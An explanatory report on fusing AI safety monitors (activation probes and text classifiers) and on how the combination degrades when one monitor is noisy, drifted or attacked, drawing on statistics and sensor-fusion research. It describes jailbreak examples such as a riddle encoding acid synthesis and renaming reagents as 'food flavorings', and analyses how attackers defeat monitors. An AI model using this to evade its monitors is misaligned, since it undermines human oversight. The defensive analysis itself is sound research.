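# Combining independent safety monitors when one signal becomes unreliable

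## Safety monitors and the ways to combine them

A safety monitor is an automatic detector that scores how likely each input, output or internal state of a language model is to be harmful. Developers run monitors alongside the model because training it to refuse dangerous requests does not stop every jailbreak (a prompt written to get around its safeguards). When a score is high enough, the surrounding system blocks the reply or sends the case for another check. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these defences, sorts them by whether they inspect the user's prompt, the model's internal features while it computes, or the reply.

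A developer with two monitors can merge their separate scores or train a single classifier on everything both monitors read. The choice affects what happens when one monitor becomes unreliable, whether because its input has turned noisy, an attacker has learned to fool it, or its scores have drifted. Researchers have rarely broken one language-model monitor on purpose inside a combined system and measured the result, so much of the evidence comes from probability theory and from studies of sensors and older kinds of detector.

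### Two monitors on one exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example of an exchange that is hard to judge. A user gives the model a riddle about capturing "winter's breath", born of "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", with clues to what these are. The model responds by describing a procedure in the same poetic terms. The riddle is a coded request for a way to make hydrochloric acid.

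A text classifier is a separate model that reads the words. An output classifier reads only the reply, so it may miss harmful content disguised as something like a fairy tale. What Cunningham and colleagues call an exchange classifier also reads the prompt, which can contain clues to the disguise. Theirs evaluates the reply in batches while the model is still writing it.

Text classifiers produce their scores in several ways. Many are language models themselves. *DARWIN* (2026) compares several of these, including ShieldGemma, which uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and others that write out a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) gives a new probability after every token (a word or piece of a word) that the reply so far is unsafe. That series must then be turned into one verdict. A rule that fires on any single high value will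 fire on stray spikes, but requiring a long run of high values would miss a harmful answer only three tokens long.

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input instead of its words. Activations are the long list of numbers that each layer of the network produces for every token as the model processes the riddle. The simplest probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each activation by a learned weight, sum the products and add a constant. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses activations from one layer near the middle of the model. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers and smooth the result over neighbouring tokens so that an isolated spike does not set off an alarm. If the model has internally identified the subject of the riddle as an acid, a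 probe may detect this even when no word of the reply reveals it.

Probes also need little extra compute, since the model computes its activations anyway. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe takes roughly 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter text classifier. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually lack.

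Both monitors can express their score as a logit, the logarithm of the odds. If $p$ is the probability of harm, the logit is $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 50% gives a logit of 0, 90% gives about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6.

### Thresholds, error rates and calibration

A monitor raises an alarm when its score passes a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases that trigger an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a filter for Bangla prompts that uses the same classifier with two thresholds, 0.43 to balance missed harmful prompts against false alarms and 0.35 for uses where recall matters more.

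Because harmful requests are rare, monitors have to run at very low false positive rates. Suppose 100,000 exchanges pass through a monitor and 10 of them are harmful. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges. Even if it also catches all ten harmful ones, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and if every alarm blocks a reply, about 1,000 harmless requests go unanswered. At 0.1% there are about 100 false alarms, and only at 0.01% do they fall to about 10, so that half the alarms are real.

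Developers set their thresholds to limit false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This approximates the false positive rate as long as nearly all of those conversations are harmless. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic get ten times the weight of missed attacks and 25 times the weight of false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks.

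Papers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can be a poor guide to performance at low false positive rates. For example, a monitor might score 1% of harmless cases above every harmful case and the rest below all of them. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but its recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% would be zero.

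Calibration can refer to a monitor's score or its threshold. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of harm, so that about 80% of the cases scoring 0.8 are harmful. A monitor can rank cases very well and still give probabilities that are far off. A threshold is calibrated if it gives the intended false positive rate, and checking this requires only harmless examples. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes how to do this for one simple filter by scoring a set of safe prompts, then placing the cut-off so that no more than, say, 1% of them exceed it. Calibrating the score requires labelled harmful cases as well. A common way to correct scores is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single constant fitted on held-out data. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tests this method on text classifiers.

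### Six designs for the same pair

Suppose the probe gives the riddle a logit of 4, the text classifier gives it −1, and either monitor on its own would raise an alarm for a logit above 3.

The simplest design averages the logits, which gives 1.5. The average needs its own alarm threshold, because averaged scores are distributed differently over harmless traffic than single scores are. The weights can also be unequal. Anthropic's production system, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, uses 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier, which would give 1.75 here. Averaging logits differs from averaging probabilities. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are nearly equal, but their logits are 4.6 and 9.2, so an extreme score shifts an average of logits much more than an average of probabilities.

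The OR rule raises an alarm if either monitor's score passes its threshold, and the AND rule does so only if both do. Only one monitor flags the riddle, so it raises an alarm under the OR rule but not under the AND rule. If each monitor flags 0.1% of harmless traffic, the OR rule flags between 0.1% and 0.2% of it, depending on how much the false alarms overlap, and the AND rule flags at most 0.1%. A fair comparison between designs therefore has to reset the thresholds so that every design has the same false positive rate.

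In stacking, a second model learns from data how to combine the scores. It might be a logistic regression with two inputs, which amounts to a weighted average with learned weights, or a more flexible model that can treat a high probe score with a low text score as a distinct pattern. Tuning the weight of an average on labelled data is a simple form of stacking. A monitor usually scores its own training examples better than new ones, so a second model fitted to those scores will give that monitor too much weight. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, avoid this by splitting the training data into five parts and scoring each part with detectors trained on the other four.

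A cascade saves money by having a cheap monitor screen everything and pass only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The first threshold can be low because exceeding it leads to a second check, not a refusal. Cascades differ in what the second stage does. In Anthropic's production system, a high probe score sends the exchange to the text classifier, and a weighted combination of both logits then decides. DeepMind's cascade, described by Kramár and colleagues, has two probe thresholds. An exchange counts as harmless below the lower one and harmful above the upper one, and in between a second language model decides alone. That model returns a verdict without a score, so there is nothing to average with the probe score. This difference matters when the probe is unreliable. A very high probe score is enough to raise an alarm in DeepMind's design, while in Anthropic's the text classifier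 can still bring the combined score back down. In both, a low enough probe score clears the exchange without running the second stage.

The sixth design, a combined-feature classifier, learns from the inputs or features of both sources together instead of from separate scores. For instance, it might take the probe's activations and a numerical representation of the text, joined into one long vector. According to *Multimodal Machine Learning* (2017), a survey of systems that mix images, sound and text, this approach can learn interactions between low-level features, which late fusion ignores. In the riddle, such an interaction might be between fairy-tale vocabulary and activations typical of chemistry, each unremarkable alone. Separate monitors are easier to upgrade, because a developer can replace one without retraining the other, although a stacking model or a threshold on top may need refitting.

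The same choice comes up even when monitors read only text. Developers can train an input classifier on prompts and an output classifier on replies, or a single exchange classifier that reads both. The exchange classifier is a combined-feature classifier over two pieces of text.

### Early, middle and late fusion

*Multimodal Classification* (2021), a survey that tried to clarify the names for these designs, notes that "early", "late", "intermediate" and "hybrid" do not always have the same definitions. For example, if two separately trained models feed their outputs to a third, *Multimodal Machine Learning* counts this as late fusion, and so do Huang, Pareek and colleagues (2020) in *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning*. *Multimodal Data Integration for Oncology in the Era of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls combining separate models' outputs intermediate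 fusion. Sharma and Patil call the design mid fusion if the third model receives raw scores and late fusion if it receives probabilities. Huang and colleagues reserve "intermediate" for networks in which the training signal runs back from the final classifier into the parts that extract the features.

From here on, late fusion means training monitors separately and combining only their scores or decisions. This includes averaged logits, the OR and AND rules, stacking and cascades. Early fusion means using a combined-feature classifier. A classifier that takes one monitor's features and the other's score is between the two, but counts as early fusion here, following Huang and colleagues.

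### Three ways for a score to fail

Noise removes information from a monitor's score. For example, the text classifier might receive a truncated reply or one in a language that was rare in its training data. The resulting errors raise some scores and lower others, and the scores for harmful and harmless cases move closer together. The AUROC falls towards 0.5, and at the extreme the score carries no information about harm.

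An attack nearly always lowers a monitor's score, and it does this on the cases the monitor is meant to catch. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made its output look like cooking text to an output classifier. Scores on the rest of the traffic stay normal, so a test on ordinary data would show no problem, even though the monitor may score the attacked cases lower than a typical harmless exchange.

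Miscalibration shifts or rescales the score, so that $z$ becomes $az + b$ with $a$ positive. Suppose the text classifier's logits all rise by 2. Its ranking of cases and its AUROC stay the same, but its old threshold of 3 is now equivalent to a threshold of 1 on the original scale, so many more harmless exchanges exceed it. Something similar can happen to a probe that outputs its highest value over all tokens. A long prompt has more tokens that could produce a high value, so scores tend to rise with length even when the content is harmless.

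These faults also need different repairs. A developer who notices a pure shift or stretch can undo it with fresh data, because the information is still in the score. Information lost to noise has to come from the other monitor. Correcting for a known attack may work until the attacker changes method. Real faults often mix the three. For example, an unfamiliar language can both add noise to a classifier's scores and shift them.

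### Separate training and independent errors

Any of these failures can affect one monitor while the others keep working (a single-source failure), or affect several at once through a shared flaw or event (a common-cause failure). The likelihood of a common-cause failure depends on whether the monitors' errors are independent, which training them separately does not guarantee.

The relevant property is conditional independence, which means that one monitor's score doesn't help predict the other's among harmful cases, or among harmless ones. The two groups must be considered separately because any two decent monitors will agree across the whole traffic, since both respond to harm. The benefit of combining them depends on whether they miss the same harmful cases and flag the same harmless ones. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful cases, 1% get past both when their errors are independent,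 and 10% when their errors are identical.

Separately trained monitors can still be connected, as Anthropic's pair shows. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe without changing the text classifiers, but they used a subset of the same exchanges the classifiers had learned from. The probe's labels came from another text classifier, fine-tuned from the same model whose activations the probe reads. If that labelling classifier misjudged some type of chemistry question, the probe could learn the same mistake. If the shared training data lacked a type of harm, both monitors could miss it. Only measurement can establish how strongly the errors of such pairs correlate in practice.

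Even if two monitors fail independently on ordinary traffic, their failures will not be independent under attack. An attacker who tries many prompts against the combined system will keep the ones that work, and under an OR rule, which flags a prompt if either monitor does, those are the prompts that both monitors miss.

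## What probability theory says when one of two monitors fails

A developer with two monitors usually wants to catch as many harmful exchanges as possible while flagging only a small, fixed share of the harmless ones. Probability theory gives an exact solution if the developer knows how each monitor's scores are distributed. The developer can also use it to calculate how much recall the system loses when one of those distributions changes but the rule for combining the scores stays the same.

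### Adding evidence from two scores

The likelihood ratio of a score measures how strongly the score indicates harm. If a score of 2 is seven times as common among harmful cases as among harmless ones, its likelihood ratio is 7. In symbols, $\Lambda(s) = f_1(s)/f_0(s)$, where $f_1$ is the density of scores among harmful cases and $f_0$ the density among harmless ones.

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, the best rule is to flag every case whose likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed cut-off. No other rule with the same false positive rate has a higher recall. Flagging a score adds to both recall and the false positive rate, and the likelihood ratio is the first increase divided by the second. To get the most recall within a limit on false positives, it therefore makes sense to flag the scores with the highest ratios first and stop at the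 limit.

With two monitors, the relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio of the pair of scores $(a, b)$. Under conditional independence, the probability of a pair is the product of the separate probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{f_1(a,b)}{f_0(a,b)} = \ln\frac{f_1^A(a)\,f_1^B(b)}{f_0^A(a)\,f_0^B(b)} = \ln\Lambda_A(a) + \ln\Lambda_B(b)$$

The best way to combine two conditionally independent monitors is to add their log likelihood ratios. In theory, this also justifies averaging their logits, because by Bayes' rule a calibrated logit equals the log likelihood ratio plus the prior log odds of harm. The prior log odds are the same for every case, so they only move the threshold.

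The lemma applies to a combined-feature classifier too, with the raw inputs in place of the scores. If the inputs of the two sources are conditionally independent, the ideal combined-feature classifier computes the same sum, so it has no advantage over adding the scores of two ideal monitors. It can do better when the inputs depend on each other, as they might in the riddle about hydrochloric acid. Developers don't know these densities, so they have to estimate the ratios from labelled examples.

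The sum is optimal only while both pairs of densities remain accurate. If monitor A stops responding to harm, each of its scores becomes equally likely in harmful and harmless cases, so its true log likelihood ratio is zero for every score. The system will still add the ratio computed from the old densities. According to *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (2007), the performance of standard tests may fall rapidly when the real distributions differ only moderately from the assumed ones.

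### A worked example

Suppose two monitors, A and B, each give harmless cases a mean score of 0 and harmful cases a mean score of 2. Within each group, each monitor's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the two monitors' errors are independent. The figures in this example come from these assumptions, not from measurements of real monitors.

For these distributions $\ln\Lambda(s) = 2s - 2$, so adding the log likelihood ratios ranks cases in the same order as averaging the scores. The average is therefore the best rule while both monitors work properly. If each design is allowed to flag 1% of harmless cases, a single monitor needs a threshold of 2.33 and catches 37% of harmful cases. The average catches 69%, because the two monitors' random errors partly cancel. The OR rule catches 49% and the AND rule 58%.

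Monitor A can then fail in three ways while the developer keeps the old rule and thresholds. It can start scoring harmful cases just like harmless ones. An attacker can push its mean score on harmful cases down to −2. Or its scores on harmless cases can drift up by 1.

| Design | Recall, both healthy | Recall, A blind | Recall, A attacked | False positives, A drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor B alone | 37% | 37% | 37% | 1% |
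| Average | 69% | 18% | 1% | 5.3% |
| OR rule | 49% | 29% | 28% | 6.2% |
| AND rule | 58% | 8% | under 0.1% | 3.9% |

Once A is blind or under attack, every fused design does worse than B would do alone. The average gives half its weight to a score that is now noise. The AND rule raises an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds, and a blind A's score does so in only 10% of cases. The OR rule loses the least because B can still raise an alarm by itself, but splitting the 1% false-positive rate between the monitors raises B's threshold from 2.33 to 2.57, where B catches only 28%.

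Under attack, averaging the two scores catches no more harmful cases than flagging 1% of them at random would. A's scores are still useful, though, because the lowest ones now indicate harm. A developer who knew this could subtract A's score from B's instead of adding it, which would bring recall back to 69%. The attacker would presumably notice and change methods.

Drift is easier to repair. If A's scores rise by 1 on both harmless and harmful cases, raising the threshold on the average by half a point restores the 1% false positive rate and the 69% recall. If only the harmless scores rise, they move closer to the harmful ones, and recall after the same repair is 42%. In the extreme case where A is stuck at a very high score, the average and the OR rule flag everything, while the AND rule flags only cases that exceed B's threshold, including 10% of harmless ones. The AND rule therefore limits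 the damage from a monitor that fails by scoring too high, and the OR rule does the same for one that scores too low.

How much the average's weakness in the table matters depends on how often A fails. If A is blind in some harmful cases and works normally in the rest, the average catches more than B alone until A is blind in 63% of harmful cases, and more than the OR rule until 66%. If A fails because of successful attacks instead, the average beats the OR rule until attackers defeat A in 43% of harmful cases. The average is therefore the better choice for a developer who expects occasional failures, and the OR rule is better for one who expects a known attack to spread to most harmful traffic.

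Stricter thresholds lower all these recalls but leave the designs in the same order. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, one monitor alone catches 14% of harmful cases. Averaging the two monitors' scores catches 40%, but this falls to 5% if monitor A can no longer distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones.

### Correlated errors and mismatched scales

The example assumes that the monitors' errors are independent. If their scores have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the recall of the average at 1% false positives is

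$$\Phi\!\left(2\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}} - 2.33\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. At $\rho = 0$ this gives the 69% from the table. At $\rho = 0.5$ it gives 49%, so more than half of the gain over a single monitor is gone, and at $\rho = 1$ the second monitor adds nothing and recall is back at 37%.

Correlation also raises the false positive rate if a developer calculates the threshold from each monitor's separate scores, assuming independence. At a correlation of 0.5, a threshold meant to give 1% false positives would give 2.9%. Setting the threshold using combined scores from real harmless traffic avoids this problem.

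A failed monitor does more harm to the average of the two scores when its errors correlate with the healthy monitor's. If A is blind and the correlation is 0.5, the average catches 12% of harmful cases, compared with 18% under independence. A's score could still be useful because it contains part of the random error in B's score. Subtracting half of A's score from B's would give a recall of 49%, which is better than B alone. A stacking model or combined-feature classifier could learn this correction if its training data included the failure. Summing separately calibrated scores can't make the correction, because a blind monitor's correct contribution to that sum is zero.

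The average also depends on the scale of each monitor's scores. Suppose A is overconfident and reports three times its proper score, so that it counts three times as much as B in the average. At the old threshold, the false positive rate rises to about 15%. After the developer resets the threshold to bring that rate to 1%, recall is 58% instead of 69%, and the system depends heavily on A. Recall then falls below 5% if A stops detecting anything, compared with 33% if B does.

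The nominal weights in a weighted average are therefore a poor guide, on their own, to each monitor's influence. Anthropic's production system uses weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which give the two monitors similar influence only if their logits have a similar spread. In the example, dividing A's scores by 3, as temperature scaling would, removes the problem. The OR and AND rules avoid it once each monitor has its own correct threshold, because they never add the two scores together.

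### Averaging probabilities instead of logits

Developers can also average probabilities. *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) compared this with multiplying them, in tasks such as recognising faces and handwritten digits. The paper's product rule multiplies the probabilities that the classifiers give each class, corrects for how common the class is, and picks the class with the largest result. The rule follows from conditional independence alone. Adding logits is the same operation on a logarithmic scale, so the average of logits in the worked example is a product rule.

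Kittler and colleagues derive their sum rule from the product by further assuming that no classifier's probability differs much from the prior probability of the class. They write each probability as $P(\omega)(1+\delta)$, where $P(\omega)$ is the prior and $\delta$ is small, multiply out, and drop every term that contains two or more $\delta$s, which leaves a sum of probabilities. They concede that the assumption is unrealistic in most applications. It fails for a good safety monitor, which might raise the probability of harm from 0.01% to 80%.

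The sum rule nevertheless did better in Kittler and colleagues' experiments. They combined four classifiers of handwritten digits, which were individually right on 91% to 95% of the test images. The sum rule was right on 98.05% and the product rule on only 84.69%, worse than any of the four. In a second experiment they verified people's identity from a frontal face image, a profile and a voice recording. The sum rule cut the error rate of the best single source from 1.4% to 0.7%, while the product rule did not reduce it.

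They explain this by how each rule responds to small errors in the probabilities. If classifier $i$ reports $P_i + e_i$ instead of the true $P_i$, the product is off by a factor of roughly

$$1 + \sum_i \frac{e_i}{P_i} \qquad\text{and the sum by}\qquad 1 + \frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i P_i}$$

If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.02 and both estimates are 0.01 too high, the product is about 50% too large and the sum about 2%. The product's relative error depends on each estimate's error divided by the true probability, so a small error in a tiny probability can change the product greatly. If one classifier gives the correct class a probability of zero, the product for that class is zero whatever probabilities the others give it. This happened repeatedly with the digits, where one classifier gave the true digit a probability of 0.00 on images for which others gave it a probability close to 1.

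This analysis assumes that errors are small compared with the probabilities themselves, so it covers estimation noise but not a monitor that has failed. It also has limited relevance to a pair of safety monitors because, as Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) proved in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*, the arithmetic and geometric means lead to the same decisions when there are two classes and two classifiers. If the priors are equal and the monitors' probabilities of harm are $p$ and $q$, the product rule chooses "harmful" when $pq > (1-p)(1-q)$. Expanding the right-hand side and cancelling $pq$ gives $p + q > 1$, which is the sum rule.

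However, the equivalence holds only when the system picks the more probable class. Safety monitors use much stricter thresholds, where the two averages can rank cases differently. For example, if the monitors give probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.5 for one exchange and both give 0.97 for another, the logits add up to 9.2 for the first and 7.0 for the second, but the average probabilities are 0.75 and 0.97.

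In the worked example, the effect of averaging probabilities depends on how common harm was in the data used to calibrate them. If half of that data was harmful, the average catches about 65% of harmful cases when both monitors are healthy, 10% when A is blind and almost none when A is under attack. The threshold on the averaged probability is then about 0.73, so even a probability of 1 from B isn't enough unless A gives at least 0.47. This is close to an AND rule. If the probabilities are instead calibrated to harm in one case out of ten thousand, nearly all of them are tiny and roughly proportional to the likelihood ratios. The larger of the two then dominates the sum, as it would under an OR rule, and the average catches about 53%, 29% and 28% of harmful cases in the same three conditions. Anyone combining safety monitors should check which of these situations applies before relying on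 the sum rule's reputation for robustness.

### Putting a floor under each score

The average of logits fails under attack because A can lower it without limit. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) makes the same point about the standard sequential test, which multiplies likelihood ratios. A single factor close to zero or infinity can ruin the product. The obvious remedy is to set a floor by replacing any score below some minimum with that minimum before averaging.

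In the worked example, a floor at 0 (the mean of the harmless scores) barely affects recall when both monitors are healthy; it stays at 69% after a small adjustment of the threshold. The floor raises recall from 18% to 21% when A is blind, and from 1% to 10% when A is under attack. A floor at 1, halfway between the harmless and harmful means, gives 62% with both monitors healthy, 28% with A blind and 25% with A under attack. If the floor rises to 2.57, the average exceeds it only when at least one score does, which is the OR rule. Raising the floor therefore moves the design from the average toward the OR rule.

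A floor does not help when scores drift upward. With the floor at 0 and A's scores for harmless cases raised by 1, the false positive rate is 5.5%, about the same as without the floor. Limiting the effect of scores that are too high requires a cap.

In *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965), the statistician Peter Huber gave floors and caps a theoretical basis. He looked for the test with the best worst-case performance when the true distributions lie somewhere near the assumed ones. In one version of the problem, each observation comes from the assumed distribution with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from an arbitrary, unknown one with probability $\varepsilon$. The best test is then the ordinary likelihood ratio test with every observation's ratio clipped to between $c'$ and $c''$. Clipping prevents even an extreme outlier from overriding the evidence of the majority,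 as the review *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) explains. More recent work extends the theory to other kinds of uncertainty. For example, *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) allows the true density to lie anywhere within a band and recovers Huber's clipping as a special case.

*Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) gives the formulas for Huber's test, which relate the height of the floor to the amount of corruption a developer expects. In the worked example, if only harmful cases are affected, a floor at 0 is right when about 4% of A's and B's scores on those cases are corrupt, and a floor at 1 is right when about 41% are. A developer who wants strong protection against a failed monitor therefore has to plan for very frequent failure and accept lower recall in normal operation.

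$\varepsilon$ is hard to choose. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's $\epsilon$-Contamination Model* (2015) points out that nobody can estimate it from the data when the corrupting distribution is unknown, and concludes that Huber's test is not applicable as it stands. Huber also assumed exact knowledge of the uncorrupted distributions. In his model, each observation has a small chance of being corrupted, whereas a monitor that has failed outright is corrupt every time. The floor still helps in that case, as the recalls above show, but Huber's guarantee no longer applies.

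### Why two monitors can't show which one is wrong

All of these designs would do better if the developer knew which monitor had failed, since dropping a blind A brings recall back to B's 37%. But the two scores don't show which one failed. Suppose A scores an exchange 0 and B scores it 2. Those scores fit equally well with a harmful exchange that A is blind to and a harmless one that B scores too high because it has drifted upwards.

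Deciding between them requires outside information, such as labelled test cases, records of how each monitor used to score harmless traffic, or a reason to think that one monitor is easier to attack. Networks that see the raw inputs as well as the scores can learn to recognise some kinds of corruption if their training included examples of it.

Past records can expose drift fairly quickly. In the worked example, a single monitor at its own threshold flags about 100 of every 10,000 harmless exchanges. After A's scores drift up by 1, it flags about 920, while B still flags about 100. This difference suggests that A has drifted only if the traffic hasn't changed in a way that affects A more than B. A new group of users who write much longer prompts could cause such a change.

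If A stops detecting harm, the same records hardly change. If 10 in 100,000 exchanges are harmful, A flags about 4 of them when it works and probably none after it fails in this way. The total of about 1,000 alarms varies by about 30 between samples by chance, so the developer can't notice that four are missing. To detect this failure, the developer needs to run known harmful examples through the monitor, and they must resemble the ones that A now misses.

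Engineers who combine reports from many sensors face the same problem. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes methods that isolate a compromised sensor when its reports deviate from what honest sensors are expected to send. These methods assume that the system can work out the statistics of honest reports. Compromised sensors may also behave honestly some of the time to avoid detection, according to *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors*.

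### What a third monitor adds

A third monitor can break the tie when A and B disagree. Suppose monitor C has the same score distributions as A and B and errs independently of both. Suppose also that the system raises an alarm when at least two of the three scores exceed a common threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, this vote catches 74% of harmful cases when all three monitors are healthy, 47% when A is blind and 45% when A is under attack. Unlike every fused pair in the example, it catches more harmful cases than a single healthy monitor even after one of its members has failed, and it does so without identifying the faulty one.

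Averaging all three scores works better when there is no attack and worse when there is one, with recalls of 87%, 49% and 12%. Kittler and colleagues suggested the median as a more robust alternative to the mean. With three monitors, the median exceeds a threshold exactly when at least two scores do, so it is the same rule as a two-of-three vote. In their digit experiment, which used four classifiers, the median reached 98.19%, slightly better than the sum rule.

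If A sticks at a high score, the majority vote needs only one false alarm from B or C to raise an alarm, and the false positive rate rises from 1% to 11%. If the same attack works on two monitors, they outvote the remaining one and recall drops to almost zero. A third monitor that shares training data or a base model with one of the others may provide much less protection than calculated here.

### Guarantees from research on faulty sensors

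In distributed detection, a fusion centre collects reports from a network of sensors and decides whether a signal is present. A sensor under an attacker's full control is called Byzantine. *Resilient Detection in the Presence of Integrity Attacks* (2014) considers an attacker who knows the true answer and all the measurements, and can change $n$ of the $m$ measurements at will. If $n$ is at least half of $m$, as when one of two monitors is compromised, the detector with the best worst case ignores every measurement and relies only on how common the signal is.

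Suppose an attacker can replace one of the two monitors' scores on each exchange. On a harmless exchange, the attacker replaces B's score with one drawn from B's harmful distribution, and on a harmful exchange, replaces A's score with one drawn from A's harmless distribution. In both cases, the fusion centre receives a score from A's harmless distribution and one from B's harmful distribution, so any rule flags both kinds of exchange equally often. Under this attack, a rule that keeps false positives to 1% therefore can't catch more than 1% of harmful exchanges. In the worked example, the average would flag 18% of each kind and the OR rule would flag 29%.

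This attacker is stronger than most people who try to jailbreak a language model, because the argument assumes the attacker can also make harmless exchanges look harmful. Someone who wants a dangerous answer only needs to lower the scores on harmful requests. If they can do this to only one monitor, the OR rule still catches 28% of harmful cases in the example, with no increase in false positives. The impossibility result matters more if someone might also want to flood the system with false alarms, or if the monitors can fail in both directions by accident.

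Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, found the same limit in a different model. Their sensors send one-bit reports, "signal" or "no signal", and make conditionally independent errors at identical rates. The fusion centre knows the fraction $\alpha$ of Byzantine sensors but not which ones they are. Suppose honest sensors detect a signal with probability $P_d$ and Byzantine ones always reverse their decisions. When a signal is present, a given report reads "signal" with probability

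$$(1-\alpha)P_d + \alpha(1-P_d)$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ this equals one half whatever $P_d$ is. The same calculation for false alarms also gives one half, so the reports contain no information. Attackers who reverse only some of their decisions have to control more sensors to have the same effect, for example 62.5% of them if they reverse 80% of their decisions.

Below one half, the guarantees are much better, at least in large networks or over long periods. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* finds that detection can become reliable as the number of reports grows. *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) considers an attack that flips the distribution of the compromised sensors' observations and a detector that takes a vote among all sensors. It proves that the attack and the detector form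 a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Protection against attack usually reduces performance when there is no attack, as the floor and the OR rule do in the worked example. There are exceptions. Ren, Yan and Mo (2017), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors*, studied a fusion centre that takes repeated measurements of one unchanging state. They compared how fast its error probability shrinks with no attacker and under the worst possible attack. For normal distributions with equal variances, as in the worked example, one detector can achieve the best possible rate in both situations. Their result concerns a long series of independent measurements, whereas a monitor typically gives one score per exchange. Some monitors score every token, but neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

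The sensor results also depend on what information the fusion centre has. Ren and colleagues assume that it has the number of sensors an attacker can compromise, and they warn that planning for a larger number is likely to hurt performance when there is no attack. They also study networks in which some sensors are guaranteed to be safe. That kind of outside knowledge would settle a disagreement between two monitors. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) derives different optimal rules for different prior information about where the Byzantine sensors are.

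For language-model monitors, the assumption that only a limited number fail is probably the hardest to justify. An attacker generally has to break into ten devices or communication channels to corrupt ten separate sensors, so limited resources restrict how many fail. A jailbreak prompt, however, reaches every monitor at once. Whether it defeats one or all of them depends on how much their weaknesses overlap, which can't be predicted from any of these theorems.

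## Sensor experiments with one corrupted or attacked source

Researchers who combine cameras, microphones and other sensors have measured what happens when one input fails and the others keep working. The measurements in this section come from systems that recognise things like cars and kitchen activities, not from monitors of language models. Kim and Ghosh (2019) gave an early account of the problem for two sources in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*.

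### Why clean data doesn't settle the weights

Kim and Ghosh start with a linear model. Suppose a system has to predict

$$y = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3$$

Source 1 supplies $z_1$ and $z_3$, and source 2 supplies $z_2$ and $z_3$. The shared part $z_3$ might be the presence of an object, which both a camera and a LIDAR (a laser range sensor) can detect. The private parts $z_1$ and $z_2$ might be the object's colour and its distance.

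To predict clean data perfectly, a model trained on both sources must give the private parts their true weights. It can give the two copies of $z_3$ any weights $g_1$ and $g_2$ that add up to the shared weight, so that $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$.

All these splits would score perfectly on clean data, but their errors differ once a source becomes noisy. If independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ is added to each of source 1's numbers, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2(\beta_1^2 + g_1^2)$, where $\beta_1$ is source 1's private coefficient and $g_1$ is its part of the shared coefficient. For example, if both private coefficients are 1, the shared coefficient is 4 and the noise variance is 1, then a model that puts all the shared weight on source 1 has an expected squared error of 1 + 16 = 17 when source 1 is noisy, but only 1 when source 2 is. A model that splits the shared weight equally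 has an error of 1 + 4 = 5 when either source is noisy.

An error of 17 can occur, but linear regression doesn't usually produce it. As Kim and Ghosh mention in a footnote, standard least squares already splits the shared weight evenly, because it picks the perfect solution with the smallest weights. An even split also gives the best protection in this example, but not when the parts unique to each source differ in importance. If $\beta_2$ is 3 instead of 1, an even split gives an error of 5 when source 1 is noisy and 13 when source 2 is. Shifting the shared weight so that source 1 carries 3 and source 2 carries 1 makes the error 10 in both cases, which lowers the worst case from 13 but raises the average from 9.

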